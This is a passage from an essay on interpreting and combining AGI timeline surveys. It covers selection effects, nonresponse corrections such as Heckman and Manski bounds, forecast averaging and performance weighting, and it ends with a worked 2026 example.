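A rough calculation by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggests that the feedback is still too weak to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger. They model the strength of each feedback loop as a product of elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by 1%.

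The finding is compatible with returns to research effort of 1.4, because that figure applies once AI does all the research. At that point, software that is 1% better provides 1% more research labour. Today it provides less, because people still do part of the work. If it provides x% more, then in the equation above, growth speeds up only if x times the returns exceeds 1. With returns of 1.4, x would have to exceed about 0.7. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains from automation haven't reached the threshold for an explosion, but they think newer systems are probably approaching it.

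The paper with senior insiders among its authors and the more cautious economic model agree on present conditions. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the two groups of researchers overlap. Whitfill helped produce the estimates of returns that Chan and colleagues use, and he is also one of Cunningham's co-authors. Chan and colleagues thank Cunningham for his feedback and cite his work for their claim about the threshold. Cunningham and Whitfill both work at METR, so METR's study of Anthropic isn't fully independent evidence either.

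### Measurements and extrapolations

The insiders differ from others mostly in what they expect next. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. These start from METR's time horizon, which had reached at least 16 hours by May 2026. Five more doublings would make it 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work. The horizon has doubled roughly every three months since 2024, and at that rate it would reach 512 hours around August 2027. At the earlier rate of one doubling every seven months, it would reach 512 hours around April 2029.

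Private information helps an insider estimate the starting point and perhaps the next doubling, but it helps much less with the other four doublings. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with companies' own research suggests that the real starting point is far lower than 16 hours.

Before relying on a company's figure, a reader should find out what it measures, who judged it and how it has changed under the same definition. Anthropic's figures differ in all three respects.

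| Figure | What it counts | Compared with | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | Research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026 | Anthropic |
| Over 80% | Production code that Claude wrote | Low single digits in early 2025 | Anthropic |
| Less than 2 times | Speed of research | The same research without AI | Anthropic |
| About 2 times | Speed of progress on well-specified tasks | March 2024 to October 2025 | METR, using Anthropic's data |

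An Anthropic employee's report that Claude led a quarter of the work in August is credible, subject to doubts about the rating. Estimates of how much that share speeds up progress are less reliable, since those of informed people differ by a factor of eight. A forecast that progress will be ten times faster in 2028 also depends on the returns to research effort under full automation, which nobody has observed. Insiders know little more about those returns than outsiders who have read the same papers, and insiders' views need a larger correction for selection.

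Companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems. Chan and colleagues say better estimates of the returns depend on this information.

Experiments on researchers would help too. In a pilot described in METR's *研究笔记*, the Chinese edition of its research notes, participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 as an assistant. Without random assignment, the keenest users could choose the better model, which would exaggerate its benefit. But a script's running time is easy to measure, so this is the kind of task AI already does best.

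## Correcting and combining the estimates

A reader who knows how a group came to be surveyed, and how well it has forecast before, still has to decide how far its answer should change their own timeline. Bayes' rule turns this into one comparison. The reader estimates how probable the survey result would be if AGI is near, and how probable it would be if AGI is far away. The ratio of the two is the likelihood ratio, and it multiplies the odds the reader started with:

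new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A 30% chance, for example, is odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43.

### What a filtered sample is worth

The reader who dismissed Conjecture's staff survey argued that a company founded on short timelines would report them whether or not they were right. That amounts to claiming that the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that AGI arrives by 2035, then learns that the staff of a company that selects for such views report early dates. The staff might do so with a probability of 0.95 if AGI is near and 0.90 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.06, and the 30% becomes 31%. Now suppose the early dates come from a group that nobody chose for its views, such as a few hundred engineers drawn at random from a large company. If the probabilities for this group are 0.6 and 0.2, the ratio is 3 and the 30% becomes 56%, even though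 the two groups could have the same median.

A filtered sample can still be strong evidence if its result is the opposite of what the filter favors. On the same assumptions, Conjecture's staff would report late dates with a probability of 0.05 if AGI is near and 0.10 if it isn't. Late dates would have halved the odds that AGI is near, cutting the probability from 30% to 18%.

These probabilities are guesses. One way to make them is to imagine that AI progress had stalled in 2023 and ask what timelines the same group would give now. A company founded on a belief in short timelines would probably have fewer staff, but those who stayed might still give early dates. Randomly chosen engineers would mostly have moved their dates later.

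Many real surveys fall between these cases. In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey on national security, the median respondent's best guess for AGI was 2032, yet only 40% of respondents put the chance of an AI catastrophe that killed 10 million or more people at 5% or higher. This makes it less likely that they were chosen because they were alarmed about AI. They may still have taken their date from the same few executives and forecasters as everyone else, so a ratio of 3 seems too high. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 give a ratio of about 1.7, which would raise the 30% to 42%. Anyone who has already counted the safety leaders' estimate of 2033 would need an even lower ratio, because 2032 is less surprising once that estimate is known.

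Changes of mind within a fixed group are easier to interpret, because differences in who joined can't explain them. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel in mid-2025, and again in April and May 2026, to rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technologies. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These shifts are small, and because everyone had seen the same nine months of news, the responses shouldn't count as 264 separate pieces of evidence. But a reader who distrusts the panel's average ratings can still learn something from the direction in which they moved.

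### Corrections for who replied

A likelihood ratio leaves the survey's figure alone and changes how much it counts. Statisticians also have ways to correct the figure itself.

The simplest correction is to publish each subgroup's answers separately. Field (2025) did this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* for 111 AI experts, out of 1,090 he had emailed. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He asked when people wanted AGI rather than when they expected it, but also how far they agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.86, people in industry 2.93 and academics 3.18. The overall average of 2.98 obscures the difference between one small group that disagreed firmly and the rest, who were near the middle.

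Subgroup reporting needs enough people in each group. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of Field's sample, and their nine published averages are all consistent with a group of seven. In a group that size, one person answering 5 instead of 1 would raise the average by 0.57. Most of them also came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, to which Field himself belonged, and splitting a sample into groups does not correct for selection within each group.

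If the surveyor knows how large each group is in the population, weighting can restore the balance. Each answer counts in proportion to

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

Suppose the AI field is 50% industry, 49% academics and 1% safety researchers. Reweighting Field's three groups to match changes their combined average only from 3.00 to 3.04, because academics and people in industry gave similar answers and the sample included few safety researchers.

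Weighting makes estimates less precise when a large group hardly replied. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, members of the Greek AI association were nearly half of everyone invited but only 26 of the 170 who answered. Restoring their share would mean counting each of the 26 about three times, which would make the 170 answers about as precise as 97 unweighted ones. If the 26 also differed from the Greek members who didn't reply, weighting would increase the resulting error.

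Inverse-probability weights extend the idea to many characteristics at once. The surveyor estimates each person's chance of replying from recorded characteristics, such as country, employer and number of papers, and then weights each reply by one over that chance. In the earlier example, 20% of the people who expected AGI in 2035 replied, compared with 10% of those who expected it in 2055. Weights of 5 and 10 would turn the 100 early and 50 late replies into 500 of each, which would return the average to the true 2045.

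But surveyors usually know reply rates only by characteristics they can look up, not by belief. The low reply rates that AI Impacts found in 2023 among women and people with a first degree from Asia would give these groups weights of about 1.5 and 1.2. If the early and late halves contain the same mix of such people, these weights leave the average at 2042. Weighting works only if, among people with the same recorded characteristics, replying is unrelated to timelines. The estimate also becomes erratic when some people were very unlikely to reply, since a respondent who had a 1% chance of replying counts as a hundred people.

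### Heckman's two steps

In the 1970s the economist James Heckman developed a model that allows people's beliefs to influence whether they reply. The surveyor first uses the whole list, including the silent people, to estimate everyone's chance of replying. Each chance corresponds to a value of λ, the same quantity as in the threshold model of who joins AI safety. The surveyor then looks at how the answers change with λ:

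average log timeline of those who reply = average for everyone − r × s × λ

The threshold model had to assume a value for r. Heckman's method estimates r × s from the data, but only if something, such as a randomly assigned payment, changes who replies without changing what they believe. AI Impacts has experimented with paying different amounts over the years, so this wouldn't be a big departure for it.

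Suppose a surveyor offers a small fee to 2,000 researchers and a large fee to another 2,000. In the first group, 10% reply, with a typical timeline of 12 years; in the second, 30% reply, with a typical timeline of 13.5 years. λ, which measures how selective the replies are, is 1.75 for the first group and 1.16 for the second. Extending a straight line through these two points to λ = 0, where everybody replies, gives a timeline of about 16.4 years.

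This large correction rests on a small difference, so it is fragile. If people's log timelines have a standard deviation of 1.1, as in the threshold model, chance alone gives the 17-year estimate a 95% range of about 11 to 25 years. The estimate also assumes that the bell curve holds for people who didn't respond even when offered the large fee.

Without a random payment or something like it, the method must rely on that assumed curve to separate selection from belief, and the estimate can then vary widely. Substitutes are hard to find. For example, having met the surveyor affects whether someone replies, but people who go to the same conferences as AI forecasters probably also have different timelines.

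### What the silent people could have said

Another economist, Charles Manski, asked how much we can conclude without assuming anything about the people who didn't reply. If a fraction f replied, and a share q of them gave a date before some year, then the share in the whole list lies between

f × q and f × q + (1 − f)

In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 10.3% of the people on the list replied. If half of them gave 2042 or earlier, the share of the whole list who would do so is somewhere between about 5% and 95%. The lower figure assumes that everyone who didn't reply would have given a later date, and the upper figure assumes that they would all have given 2042 or earlier.

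For a median, the bounds depend only on the response rate f. If 80% reply, the true median lies between the respondents' 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles. The bounds widen as f falls, and at one half or below there are none, because the nonrespondents could have put the median anywhere. Of Müller and Bostrom's four groups, only the AGI conference participants had a response rate above one half; the philosophy conference fell just short, at 49%. At the AGI conference 65% replied, so the true median could be anywhere from the respondents' 23rd percentile to their 77th.

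The method is more useful when few answers are missing, as when some people dropped out of AI Impacts' 2023 survey or skipped a question. Even in the worst case, the true medians for extinction risk were no lower than the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which left the medians unchanged.

Adding an assumption narrows the bounds. For instance, a reader confident that the missing people would have given later dates can treat the safety leaders' 2033 as the earliest date that informed people in general would plausibly give. This modest claim may be all the survey supports, and it could still be wrong, since two of the three people Müller and Bostrom persuaded to answer late gave earlier dates than their group.

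All of these methods start from a list, and none can recover the views of people who were never on it. Someone who left AI safety in 2019 because AGI seemed remote had no chance of appearing among the 59 safety leaders, so inverse-probability weighting can't account for them. The threshold model can only guess at the effect of such people, because it has none of their answers. One commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* suggested checking whether the organisers had invited the strongest critics of the consensus from each school of thought. He didn't know who had been invited but expected the summit to do neither very well nor very badly on this test.

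### Averaging several forecasts

The groups' forecasts still differ after a reader has corrected each one as far as possible. Averaging the dates is the crudest way to combine them. If half the forecasters are sure of 2030 and the other half are sure of 2060, the average is 2045, a date they all reject. Sarma and colleagues raise a related objection to averaging forecasts as if they were data points. Some forecasters expect today's methods to reach AGI with more computing power, while others think a new idea is missing, and neither view implies a date halfway between.

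Averaging the probabilities for each year, as AI Impacts does, avoids much of this problem, because the combined forecast shows a rise around 2030 and another around 2060. Averaging also keeps the long delays that a median leaves out. Another commenter on the safety leaders' results pointed out that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, known for short timelines, had 80% ranges for superintelligence of 2027 to 2195 and 2028 to 2165.

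The main alternative is to average the log odds, which are ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, and then convert the result back to a probability. This usually makes little difference. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%. Averaging these two probabilities directly gives 56%, and averaging their log odds gives 57%.

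The methods give very different results when someone is nearly certain. The plain average of 70%, 30% and 0.1% is 33%, but averaging their log odds gives 9%. The lower figure is better if the person who said 0.1% has a proof that the event can't happen soon, but if they only meant to express strong doubt, it gives a carelessly chosen number too much influence over two considered estimates. Few people have practice with tiny probabilities for AGI, so it seems safer to average probabilities, or to limit how extreme an answer may be before averaging log odds.

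An average can also be too close to 50%. Suppose three people start at 50%, and each then finds a different piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had all three pieces would reach 93%. Extremising corrects for this by multiplying the average log odds by a factor above 1, which pushes the result away from 50%. The right factor here is 3, but it would be 1 if all three had read the same article.

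Extremising did well in the geopolitical forecasting tournaments that US intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011, where forecasters brought different knowledge to questions that resolved within months. It suits the safety leaders much less, because they share so many sources. When people are equally reliable and their errors are equally correlated, the right factor is the effective number of judgements, which came out below 2 for the 59 leaders. A factor of 1.6 would leave their 50% date at 2033 and cut the chance of AGI by 2030 from 25% to about 15%. The forecast would then look more precise, but any error in the estimated correlation would make that precision wrong too.

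### Weights from past performance

Equal weighting gives a careless forecaster as much influence as a careful one. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk analysis, developed a method that weights experts by their scores on test questions whose answers the organiser knows but they don't. For each question, experts give a median estimate, a lower bound they think the answer has a 5% chance of falling below, and an upper bound they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

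Calibration measures whether the correct answers fall inside an expert's ranges as often as the expert claimed. With ten questions, about one answer should fall outside. If four do, the expert is probably overconfident, since a well-calibrated person would miss that many only about 1% of the time. Information measures how narrow the ranges are, so that nobody can score well just by giving very wide ones. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and anyone whose calibration is below a set cutoff gets no weight. Calibration scores vary far more between experts than information scores do, so one or two experts often get most of the weight.

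Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies in 2017. Performance weights beat equal weights in all but one of them when they scored the forecasts on the same questions they had used to set the weights, which is an easy test. When they set the weights on some questions and scored the forecasts on the others, performance weights still usually won, but by less. Robert Clemen had argued in 2008 that the advantage on unseen questions was too uncertain to rely on. Equal weights are hard to beat by much because performance weights are estimated from only a handful of questions.

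Choosing test questions is a further difficulty for AGI. Benchmark scores and company revenue are available, but in the 2025 AI Digest survey, people with early and late HLMI dates forecast benchmarks about equally well. Weights based on benchmark questions would therefore leave the combined date roughly where equal weights put it. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding how to weigh technical knowledge against forecasting skill. They also cite an analysis of 95 older AI timeline predictions in which experts' dates were indistinguishable from non-experts'.

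That is a good argument against letting a few people with excellent short-term scores dominate an AGI forecast. It doesn't rule out a milder use of the method, such as giving no weight to anyone whose 90% ranges are wrong half the time.

### Asking what others will say

Dražen Prelec, who studies decision-making at MIT, developed methods that ask people both for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. For example, many people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect most others to agree. People who know it is Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered. The correct answer therefore gets more votes than the group as a whole predicted, even if it loses. Prelec and his colleagues proposed choosing the answer that is "surprisingly popular" in this sense. In their 2017 experiments, this method made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting.

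An earlier version, which Prelec called the Bayesian truth serum, uses the same comparison to reward honesty. It pays people more when their answer is more common than the group predicted and when they accurately predict others' answers. If the group is large and its members share the same beliefs before considering their private evidence, each does best by telling the truth when the others do too.

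Two questions in *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) allow a rough test. In early 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. Respondents estimated the chance that such systems would exist by 2040, then guessed the median estimate in their own expert group.

| Group | Average guess of the group's median | Actual median |
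|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy (18 people) | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds research (18) | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy and other academic fields (20) | 33.2% | 35% |
| Professional forecasting (7) | 30.4% | 15% |

If we apply Prelec's reasoning loosely, the AI experts' answers suggest that 50% is too low, because high estimates were more common than they expected. The forecasters' answers suggest that 15% is too high, so the method moves two estimates of the same event further apart.

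Selection could produce this pattern even if nobody had private knowledge. The AI experts may have guessed what AI experts in general think, while the people who agreed to take a survey on digital minds may have been unusually open to the idea. Caviola and Saad consider this explanation and another, that social pressure keeps people from stating short timelines in public, so everyone underestimates how common they are. They don't claim to know which is right. One respondent had expected high estimates from the digital minds researchers because of who would choose to take part.

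A "surprisingly popular" early date in a survey of insiders may therefore just show that the surveyor reached the people most likely to give one. Skill at guessing others' answers doesn't identify better forecasters of AI either. Caviola and Saad tested about 50 correlations between that skill and people's other answers. Four were statistically significant, but none remained so after correcting for the number of tests. They add that a good guesser may simply have known who else was in the sample.

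The summit's organisers could also ask safety leaders to predict the median date that researchers will give in AI Impacts' next survey. If the leaders predict it accurately and still give much earlier dates themselves, they at least know that they are unusual and have some reason to disagree. If they expect the researchers to agree with them, they have probably assumed that the whole field shares the views of their own circle.

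Prelec's methods require both a person's own answer and their prediction of others' answers. LEAP's question about a "rapid" scenario asked only for the prediction, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's correction, so these methods won't work with its responses.

### A worked example from 2026

The three groups this comparison has followed most closely can show how much the choices matter. Counting from February 2026, the safety leaders' median was 7 years away, the AI researchers' HLMI date 16 years and the LEAP experts' date 24 years. What follows is an illustration, not a forecast, because the groups answered different questions and LEAP's date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100.

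On a log scale, the equal-weight average of the three is their geometric mean:

(7 × 16 × 24)^(1/3) ≈ 13.9 years, or 2040

Someone who thinks the safety leaders know more might give them half the weight and the other two groups a quarter each. The combined estimate is then 11.7 years, or 2038. Even this strong a preference for the safety leaders moves the estimate by only two years, because the other groups still have half the weight.

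The next step is to correct the safety leaders' timeline for selection. In the threshold model, with 1% of people joining, a standard deviation of 1.1 and a joining correlation of 0.2, the typical joiner's timeline is shorter than the typical person's by a factor of 1.8. Multiplying the leaders' 7 years by 1.8 gives 12.6 years, and the equal-weight average becomes 16.9 years, or 2043.

But the other two groups have a record of underestimating AI progress, and it would be odd to correct one known error and ignore the other. Nobody can say how much that record should shorten their AGI timelines, but suppose it justifies cutting both by a quarter, to 12 and 18 years. If the safety leaders' timeline stays at 7 years, the average becomes 2037. Adding the selection correction moves it back to 2040.

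| Safety leaders | Researchers and LEAP experts | Equal weights | Half the weight on safety leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years, as given | 16 and 24 years, as given | 2040 | 2038 |
| 12.6 years, corrected for selection | 16 and 24 years, as given | 2043 | 2042 |
| 7 years, as given | 12 and 18 years, corrected for underestimation | 2037 | 2036 |
| 12.6 years, corrected for selection | 12 and 18 years, corrected for underestimation | 2040 | 2040 |

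The corrections cancel here because of the sizes chosen for them. With a joining correlation of 0.15, shortening the other two timelines by a fifth would cancel the selection correction. People with short timelines have also underestimated some results, such as company revenue and hacking scores, so a reader might shorten the safety leaders' corrected timeline by a quarter too, which gives 2039. A reader who applies only the correction that suits their existing view can move the date by about three years in either direction.

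Averaging probabilities gives nearly the same midpoint. The safety leaders' and LEAP experts' published dates both imply that a typical person's own uncertainty has a standard deviation of about 0.8 on the log scale. If the same holds for the researchers, the average of the three uncorrected forecasts gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2033, 50% by 2040 and 75% by 2053. The range from 2033 to 2053 matters more for most plans than whether the midpoint is 2037 or 2043.

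The choice of question matters more than any of the corrections in the table. Replacing the researchers' date for HLMI (16 years away) with their date for full automation of labour (72 years away) moves the equal-weight average from 2040 to 2049.
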